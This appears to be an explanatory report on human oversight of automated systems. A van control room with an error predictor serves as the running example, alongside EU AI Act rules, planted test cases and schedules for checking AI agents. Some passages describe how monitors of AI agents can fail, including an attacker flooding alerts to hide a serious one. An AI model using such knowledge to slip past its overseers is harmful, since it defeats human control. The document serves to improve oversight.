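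### The observer who sees only alerts

If the supervisor sees only what the predictor flags, their causal power stays the same, but their epistemic access changes. The table shows the earlier example of 50 serious errors in 10,000 intervals, before and after new vans cut the predictor's sensitivity from 90% to 50%.

| | Errors the supervisor has the power to stop | Errors the supervisor knows about |
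|---|---|---|
| Supervisor watching without a predictor | 50 | 35 |
| Supervisor seeing only alerts, old vans | 50 | 45 |
| Supervisor seeing only alerts, new vans | 50 | 25 |

With the old vans, the alerts reveal ten more errors than watching would, but with the new vans they reveal ten fewer. An inspector who checked only that the stop button worked would not notice this difference.

Even the figure of 45 is an overestimate, because epistemic access includes knowing what to do, and a supervisor who hasn't been watching a van may not know how to help.

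Self-control may suffer too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, and conclude that such oversight would be ineffective. Intentions depend partly on the employer. If the manager counts every needless stop against the supervisor, even a conscientious supervisor has a reason to let doubtful alerts pass. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability may make people more attentive, but that someone who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding.

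*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea from the theory of computation to describe the observer's power more precisely. It treats the machine as a program that sometimes consults a human. A consultation is a *real query* if different answers can lead the program to different possible outputs, not counting an emergency stop. If there are no real queries, the human is doing *trivial monitoring*, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject. If the planner offers several routes, there is one real query, at the end. If the driver and planner work out the route together, there are many.

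A supervisor who can only stop a van is doing trivial monitoring, while one who can also advise the driver has more influence. Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to stop can be crucial for safety, but suspect that people with no other power are especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to use it. Their classification doesn't account for what the human knows, so a supervisor with many options and no information would rank highly. This is why they cover poor information separately, in a list of ways that oversight can fail.

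Offloading also requires someone to oversee the predictor. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision as it is made from those who check and correct decisions afterwards, for instance by reading logs. In the van example, the supervisor can influence what happens in the 1,040 flagged intervals. Unless the supervisor looks at other feeds unprompted, a human can check the remaining 8,960 only afterwards, and the company has to assign someone to do it.

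### Does better information give the observer more control?

The argument for offloading monitoring is that people can use a power well only if they know when to use it. Sterz and colleagues list preselecting cases as one way to improve epistemic access. In hiring, for example, a tool could set aside the applicants whom an AI system had obviously assessed fairly, so that a human could concentrate on the rest. By the same reasoning, a van supervisor who is aware of 45 errors has more real control than one who is aware of 35.

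That argument needs a reliable predictor. Sterz and colleagues describe a more rigorous kind of preselection, *conformal prediction*, in which the program produces a set of possible answers that satisfies

P(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is an error rate that the designers choose in advance. If the set contains only one answer, the program goes ahead. If it contains more, a human chooses. On certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from the set.

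A predictor can meet this guarantee and still miss every rare failure. If α is 5%, a predictor that always answered "no serious error" would meet it, because that answer is right for 99.5% of intervals, but the supervisor would never hear about any of the 50 errors. The designers would need a separate guarantee for the intervals that end in an error. The method also assumes that new cases resemble the ones the designers used to set it up, so the guarantee might not hold after the change of vans.

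Ben Green makes the opposing case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. According to Laux's summary, Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies assign to them. Green also argues that the policies can be harmful, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the human who supposedly checks it. Laux adds some evidence that this defence works on the public, because people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop.

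Green's conclusion about human ability may be too sweeping. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which people caught automated systems' errors, and describe the research as mixed. But the point about legitimacy holds as long as nobody has checked whether people are any good at oversight. If a regulator allows the vans on the road because a supervisor is watching, the company has little incentive to find out how many errors the supervisor catches. Green would make organisations produce such evidence before they rely on human oversight. That would also test the case for offloading, since the company would have to compare the errors its supervisors catch with and without the predictor.

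### A drone heading for a stadium

Christen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary attack. A drone that seems to be carrying a bomb is flying towards a sports stadium, and a defence system can bring it down with nets fired from other drones. The bomb will probably explode when the drone hits the ground, so someone has to decide where to bring the drone down. An AI system calculates possible crash sites and selects one. A human supervisor can confirm the choice or veto it and pick another.

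The AI system selects a park because its data show few people there. The supervisor is in a hurry and doesn't check. The local kindergarten is holding its annual garden party there, and many children die. Christen and colleagues expect the blame to fall on the supervisor, who could hardly have known better. The supervisor could veto the choice but had too little of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Humans in this position risk becoming "moral scapegoats".

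The paper's alternative reverses the roles. The AI system supplies the flight path and the possible crash sites but recommends nothing, and the human decides. The system intervenes only if the human's choice is clearly wrong or if it detects signs that stress is causing a mistake, much as the predictor does in the van control room. In this version, the operator checks who is in the park and chooses another site, where more people are likely to die. The AI system objects and recommends the park. The operator then makes the final choice and takes responsibility for it.

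This makes responsibility clearer, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the human checks the park in only one version. A supervisor with a veto could also have checked, given the time. The AI system has no information about the kindergarten in either version, so a tired operator might give in to its objection and send the drone into the garden party after all. Clear responsibility also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, since this operator deliberately chose the more crowded site.

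An experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues, which Christen and colleagues summarise, gives another reason to doubt vetoes. Participants made similar decisions about drones, either choosing for themselves with advice or supervising a decision-maker whose choices they could veto. Their role made no apparent difference to how much they trusted the adviser or decision-maker. They trusted an AI system more than a human expert, but considered it less morally responsible.

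### Who answers for a missed error?

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The case appears in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The car's safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that this kept her from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to keep its safety drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

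Madeleine Elish has called a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to Chiodo and colleagues, a human in the loop can likewise protect a faulty system by taking the blame, so the system stays in use.

Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, several people can be responsible at once. The safety driver could have braked and could have put the phone away, but Uber could also have monitored its safety drivers better, so her responsibility doesn't remove the company's.

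Responsibility is harder to assign for the five errors that the van predictor misses. If the manager has told the supervisor to watch only flagged feeds, the supervisor could have stopped those vans but had no way of knowing that they should, so by this definition the supervisor is not responsible. The manager knew that about five errors in 50 would get through, though not which ones, and could have lowered the alarm threshold or hired a second supervisor to watch the other feeds. Responsibility for these errors has therefore moved at least partly to the manager, who may never have seen a feed.

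Taken literally, the definition would also excuse a supervisor who didn't know about the errors because they neglected to check the other feeds. Most people would blame them for not knowing. How much blame is fair depends on what the employer could reasonably expect, given how often people check less once automation has proved reliable. The EDPS recommends that after a missed alert, investigators ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage, rather than why the controller didn't act.

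### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its main oversight duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, includes systems intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. The van predictor probably qualifies, though this is arguable because the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines can exclude routine tools with little effect on workers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*. Even if a manager makes the final decision, a system may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences how a human evaluates workers, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

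The high-risk system here is the predictor, so the Act requires human oversight of the predictor, not of the drivers. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and halt the system. A van supervisor who saw only alerts would find it hard to detect malfunctions, because alerts reveal false alarms but not misses. Halting the predictor would not stop a van, and would leave the supervisor with six feeds they had lost the habit of watching.

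The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Employers must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system. Neither article mentions the overseer's intentions, which an employer's targets can shape.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. The vehicle rules in the table come from separate legislation.

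| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for the uses in Annex III, such as monitoring workers | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Drowsiness warnings in vehicles | 6 July 2022 for new types, 7 July 2024 for all new vehicles |
| Distraction warnings in vehicles | 7 July 2024 for new types, 7 July 2026 for all new vehicles |

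High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private van company that installed its predictor in November 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years. The amendments also softened a general duty to make staff competent with AI. The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires employers to support their staff's "AI literacy" but not to guarantee any particular level.

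It is also unclear what would count as effective oversight. Companies can show that they comply by following official technical standards, and the Commission asked for standards on human oversight in 2023. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

If software drives the vans, most of the Act doesn't apply to it directly. Motor vehicles have their own safety legislation, which is supposed to adopt equivalent requirements later.

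Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 already requires a simple kind of predictor in new cars, vans, lorries and buses. One system must estimate the alertness of the driver, who is the operator, and warn them if they seem drowsy. Another must warn them when they are distracted. The regulation forbids making the data available to third parties and requires its immediate deletion after processing. A company that wanted to send such results to a supervisor would therefore need a separate system, which could come under the AI Act's rules on monitoring workers.

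The AI Act already bans using such a system to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). Bird & Bird's *AI & the Workplace* gives detecting driver fatigue as an example of a permitted use. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the exception does not cover general monitoring of stress levels at work, so an employer who estimated drivers' stress from skin conductance, as some of the takeover researchers did, would be taking a legal risk. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but had announced no action about a year after it took effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

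### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions about the oversight of automated decisions. A supervisor who waits for alerts relies on the two that concern the technology: that the system will encounter only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over to a human when something unusual happens.

Seven of the assumptions the EDPS warns against concern how people and systems interact. It warns against assuming that automation leaves people's judgement unaffected, that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it, or that overseers have the authority to disagree with the system and a workable way of doing so. It also warns against assuming that combining people and machines always improves decisions, that explanations always help, or that oversight can make up for a poor system. The remaining three assumptions are that overseers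 know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

Poland's public employment service shows how people can have formal authority to override a program but little practical ability to do so. From 2014 to 2019, the service used a program to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the program, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

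Australia's Robodebt scheme issued debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. The EDPS considers that staff in theory had the power and the understanding to override the system. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees sent them out without proper review. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, though the intentions of the managers who set the targets arguably mattered most.

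The EDPS chose these cases because oversight had failed, so they can't show how often it fails. Most of them involve decisions about benefits, grades or medical treatment, which people could have taken longer to review. The van supervisor, who has only seconds, would probably find it even harder to make time to disagree.

### Privacy and the right to disagree

Monitoring also affects the drivers. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 57*, part of the Act's explanation of its rules, justifies the high-risk label for worker monitoring by its possible effects on people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights. A predictor that tracks gaze and heart rate collects far more about a driver than a supervisor would by glancing at a screen. The predictor could also give drivers some privacy if the control room showed the supervisor only flagged feeds, but the supervisor would then have no chance to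 catch unflagged errors.

Alerts can also mislead a manager who uses them to judge drivers. In the 10,000-interval example, each of the six drivers would get about 173 alerts in a 14-hour period, of which seven or eight would be real. Ranking drivers by number of alerts would mostly rank them by false alarms. Drivers who wear glasses or sit unusually close to the camera might rank poorly for that reason alone.

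A driver who loses work because of such a score may have a right to challenge it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, generally lets people object to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law permits such decisions, people can usually still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Laux points out that even nominal human involvement might take a decision outside this rule. European data-protection authorities have tried to prevent this by insisting that the involvement be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". It would be hard to argue that a manager met that standard if they dismissed whichever driver had the highest score without looking at any of the driving.

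The prediction itself is harder to contest. If the predictor flags van four and the supervisor stops it, nobody can prove that the error would have happened. The driver could ask for the recording and for figures on how often similar alerts are followed by an error when nobody steps in, but providing either requires the company to keep detailed records of its drivers. The mandatory warning systems in new vehicles protect privacy by deleting their data immediately, which also leaves a driver who thinks a warning was wrong without evidence.

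## Which arrangements cut the load and keep the observer useful?

The manager of the van control room has several options between having the supervisor watch six feeds all day and having them wait for an alarm. Some reduce the supervisor's work by selecting which moments they see. Others add work to help the supervisor judge the predictor or to find out how many errors everyone is missing. Hardly any both save work and provide these checks, so the manager would have to combine options and spend some of the saved time on the extra work.

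### Showing uncertainty and context

A predictor that gives van two a 1% chance of a serious error could also show how uncertain that estimate is. It might display a range, such as 0.5% to 20%, or "not assessed" when glare hides the driver's eyes. The supervisor could then use spare time to watch the feeds with unreliable scores. This fails if the predictor cannot detect when its data are poor. It may give as narrow a range for a new type of van as for the old ones, even though it has no data on the new type.

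*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* applies the idea to approvals for AI agents. Its monitor tracks where each file came from and classes an action as allowed, a violation or unknown, so that missing evidence does not count as evidence of safety. The approval screen repeats the user's original restriction and describes the combined effect of the agent's steps, for instance that a report going to an auditor was built from raw invoices. In an experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

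| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Description and exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

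Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which also raised their workload by more than half. Organising the information may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment its effect on unsafe approvals could have been anything from a decrease of 20 percentage points to an increase of 4. The experiment did not test the "unknown" label separately.

Background information can help people reject bad advice. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) had online participants decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Some saw only charts of the proposed landing. Others first saw the satellite positions, the weather and the entry angle, and some of this group also had to answer questions about that information. Everyone made a provisional decision, saw the AI system's recommendation and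 could then change their mind. Ninety people worked with a system that was always right, and another 90 with one that was right 60% of the time.

When the system was always right, the extra information made little difference to final decisions, because people without it tended to switch to the system's answer. When the unreliable system was wrong, people with the information agreed with it significantly less often (p = 0.0006), but those who had answered questions about it still accepted roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations. People with the information also reported more effort and mental demand.

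The benefit probably came from the extra information rather than from answering before seeing the advice, since everyone had to answer first, and doing so did not help the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment. But the test favored the extra screens, because the unreliable system failed only in certain weather, which the screens showed. The designers of a real predictor may not know which facts would expose its mistakes. The Mars task also had no time limit. If an alert about van four came with ten seconds of recorded driving, watching it would take a third of the time the supervisor has to act.

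### Checking a random sample

The supervisor could also watch a random sample of the intervals that the predictor did not flag. In the 10,000-interval example, five of these 8,960 intervals end in a serious error. Checking 1% of them, or about 90 intervals, takes 45 minutes of a 14-hour period and finds an average of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 errors per period. At that rate, the supervisor would find one error every 20 periods, after about 15 hours of checking, and so would rarely rescue a van this way.

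The sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many errors the predictor misses, but slowly. Suppose the new vans arrive and the number of unflagged errors rises from 5 to 25 per period. Over 24 periods, the supervisor would find an average of six errors in the sample, compared with 1.2 if nothing had changed. If the manager treated four or more as a warning, they would detect the change about 85% of the time and get a false warning about 3% of the time when nothing had changed. By then, however, the predictor would have missed about 600 errors. These figures assume that the supervisor recognises every error in the sample.

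A reviewer finds more errors by checking the unflagged intervals with the highest scores. If the scores follow the two bell curves assumed earlier, about four of the five unflagged errors are among the 2,000 or so intervals just below the alarm threshold. Watching 90 of those finds 0.18 errors on average, more than three times as many as a random sample. But an unfamiliar kind of error might get a very low score, and a reviewer who looks only near the threshold would miss it. The manager therefore needs to keep at least part of the sample random.

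### Planting test cases

Airports make up for the shortage of real cases with a method called threat image projection, in which X-ray machines add prerecorded images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the machine added it. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. The machine records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

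Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a smuggled item. But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for planted threats. An organisation can therefore use planted cases to compare observers or follow them over time, but the scores overstate how many real threats observers would catch.

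Each observer also needs many planted cases, because some are much harder than others. Buser and colleagues measured the *reliability* of the scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the threats were hard enough. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what a longer test would achieve:

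r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

where r₁ is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. Doubling the number to 200 would raise the reliability from 0.7 to 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. That matters because the usual advice is to require at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone's job. If these figures carried over to the van control room, a supervisor who met two planted errors per shift would need 100 shifts to reach that standard.

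Planted threats sometimes look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The same researchers had 83 other screeners search these images for *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). Threats at odd angles to the rest of the contents were slightly easier to find. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

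Planted cases can make observers better at finding rare targets, as well as measure their performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, each target letter appeared in a tenth of the ordinary trials. Mixing in trials that always contained a target raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms.

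However, when all the extra trials contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials changed which shapes students looked at first, without making them check more shapes. If all the planted errors involve drifting, a supervisor might similarly notice more drifting vans but be no quicker to spot smoke coming from a van.

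Planting errors also creates work. The airport added threats to 2.9% of bags. Planting errors in the same share of unflagged intervals would mean about 260 in 14 hours, or one every three minutes. While the supervisor deals with a planted error on one van, the other five keep moving, whereas a bag can wait while the screener checks it again. The company could put the planted errors on a seventh feed of recorded driving, though supervisors might soon work out which feed it was.

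Planted cases can also show when observers tire. A newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA (2018) describes an airport study in which screeners' hit rate under high workload began to fall after ten minutes and fell faster as the shift went on. But someone has to collect and analyse the results. *Aviation Security* (2016), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Transportation Security Administration had incomplete planted-threat data for every year from 2009 to 2014 and had not analysed the data nationally. The agency had also concluded that pass rates in one of its covert-testing programmes were probably too high.

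### Adjusting alerts to the observer's load

An alarm threshold that suits a quiet afternoon may produce more alarms than the supervisor can handle in heavy rain. With *adaptive allocation*, software raises or lowers the threshold according to how busy the observer seems. Some earlier systems estimated this from brain activity or heart rate, which requires people to wear sensors at work.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating an observer's cognitive load from the surroundings. Their example is a submarine watchstander who helps track nearby vessels and also monitors a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices. An AI system investigates each alert and writes out its reasoning for the watchstander to review, but it produces more explanations than the watchstander can read.

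The submarine already records most of what the software needs. The proposed rules class the watchstander's load as high if, for example, the vessel is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 contacts or has manoeuvred three or more times in the past hour. They usually class the load as low in deep water. A separate estimate covers the risk of an attack from outside, which rises when the submarine is using its communications links.

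The software then selects a level of review for each alert. It can handle the alert automatically and log it, show the watchstander the riskiest step in the AI system's reasoning, or show all the reasoning. If the submarine can communicate, the software can also send the case to a team on shore. It assigns the watchstander's limited time to the most valuable reviews first. It raises the risk threshold for interrupting the watchstander as load rises, and lowers it as the risk of outside attack grows.

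Conklin and colleagues include two safeguards. An audit log keeps every alert the software handled by itself, so that someone can later examine the decision to hide it. The software also periodically forces the watchstander to review a sample, which provides a check and is meant to counter the complacency people develop when automation always behaves the same way.

Nobody has tested the proposal. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that these records can predict when people review alerts badly, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". The thresholds are also provisional. The estimate covers the whole control room, so it cannot distinguish a rested watchstander from an exhausted one. An attacker might also manipulate the estimate. The paper excludes some signals for this reason, but its description of the software lists alert volume as an input. A flood of minor alerts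 might therefore help hide a serious one.

A bigger problem is that errors may be most common when the observer is busiest. Suppose the van control room raises its threshold for the busiest fifth of the day, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% during those hours. Based on the earlier threshold table, alerts would fall from 1,040 to about 860. If errors are spread evenly over the day, the predictor would miss 8 of 50 instead of 5. If half of them happen in the busiest fifth, it would miss about 13. A second supervisor during those hours would cost more but would not hide any alerts.

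### Choosing when to ask

A person overseeing an AI agent can often choose when to check its work. Checking every step is tedious, but if they wait until the end, an early mistake may have ruined everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate which checks would minimise the total time.

They first watched eight people use agents. When a result was wrong, people usually went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The model is based on this pattern. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j, the expected time to finish is roughly

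T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [d(m) + r(m) + T\*(m − 1)]

c is the time needed to confirm the result at step j, d(m) the time to find and correct an error at step m, and r(m) the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j. T\*(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers every step between i and j. The program works backwards from the last step, choosing the best next check for each starting point.

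For example, if an agent makes an error at step 2 of a ten-step task and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent redoes four, which saves 100 seconds if each step takes 20 seconds. If the error is at step 9, the agent redoes two steps either way, so the earlier check only adds time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. It cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the schedule.

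The experiment probably overstates the time saved. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, but about a third of tasks would have had none at the accuracy the researchers assumed. In their model, the researchers also assumed that users notice an error whenever they check. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, and programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study left most silent defects unfixed.

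The calculation also counts only time, so it treats permanently deleting a file as no worse than a typing error that takes equally long to correct. As an agent becomes more accurate, the model schedules fewer checks, which gives users less practice at finding its remaining mistakes. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Reserving steps for people

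Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, propose permanently reserving certain steps, which they call *non-delegable junctures*, for human judgement. People set the standard for good work at these steps, so a step would lose its purpose if a machine did it. In their example, a research method for sorting interviews and other texts into categories, people must choose the background knowledge that the AI system relies on, decide whether to accept each change to the categories, and discuss the finished categories with colleagues or the people under study.

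The software enforces this by refusing to continue until a person has recorded the decision. An AI agent can suggest categories, but a different agent applies them, and neither can change the approved version. The human does not have to watch either agent continuously, which could save a lot of work. Lehle and Kaesmayr do not test whether it does, or whether the decisions are any better.

Requiring a person to complete a step doesn't guarantee that they think about it. Claude Code users approve almost all permission requests, and a tired researcher could approve new categories just as automatically. Steps reserved for a person are most promising when they are rare and the person has time to think. In the van control room, they could include changing the alarm threshold, approving a new type of van to use with the predictor, and restarting a van after an emergency stop. They would not help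 the supervisor decide within thirty seconds whether van four is about to hit a lorry.

### What to measure before cutting staff

A company that wants to have each supervisor oversee twelve vans should test the arrangement while it still has enough supervisors to watch six each. One supervisor could handle alerts from all twelve while a colleague watches the same feeds and steps in if needed.

The company needs to know how many errors the predictor misses. Alerts can't show this, so the company has to combine random review of unflagged cases with records of collisions, damage and near misses. It should repeat the measurement whenever the vans, the routes or the predictor change.

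The company also needs to know how well supervisors catch errors with the predictor switched off. Real errors are too rare to measure this quickly, so the company could test supervisors on recorded driving with known outcomes. If a supervisor catches 70 of 100 recorded errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 80%. Repeating the test every few months with different recordings would show whether supervisors were losing the skill. The company should also plant errors while the predictor is on and measure how many of the unflagged ones supervisors catch, since that depends on how often they look.

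The time to intervene should run from the alert until the van is safe, not just until the supervisor clicks on the alert. An average may not show how often responses are dangerously slow. If supervisors usually respond in 12 seconds but take more than 30 for one alert in ten, they will be too late for about a tenth of the flagged errors. The test should include simultaneous alerts and vans that the supervisor has not looked at for hours.

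Suppose the predictor flags 45 of every 50 errors, and tests show that a supervisor with six vans catches 20% of the unflagged errors and responds too late to 10% of the flagged ones. Of every 50 errors, the supervisor misses 4 and responds too late to 4.5, a total of 8.5. With twelve vans, the supervisor might catch only 5% of the unflagged errors and respond too late to 30% of the flagged ones. About 18 errors in 50 would then be missed or handled too late, more than the 15 that a supervisor with six vans misses without a predictor.
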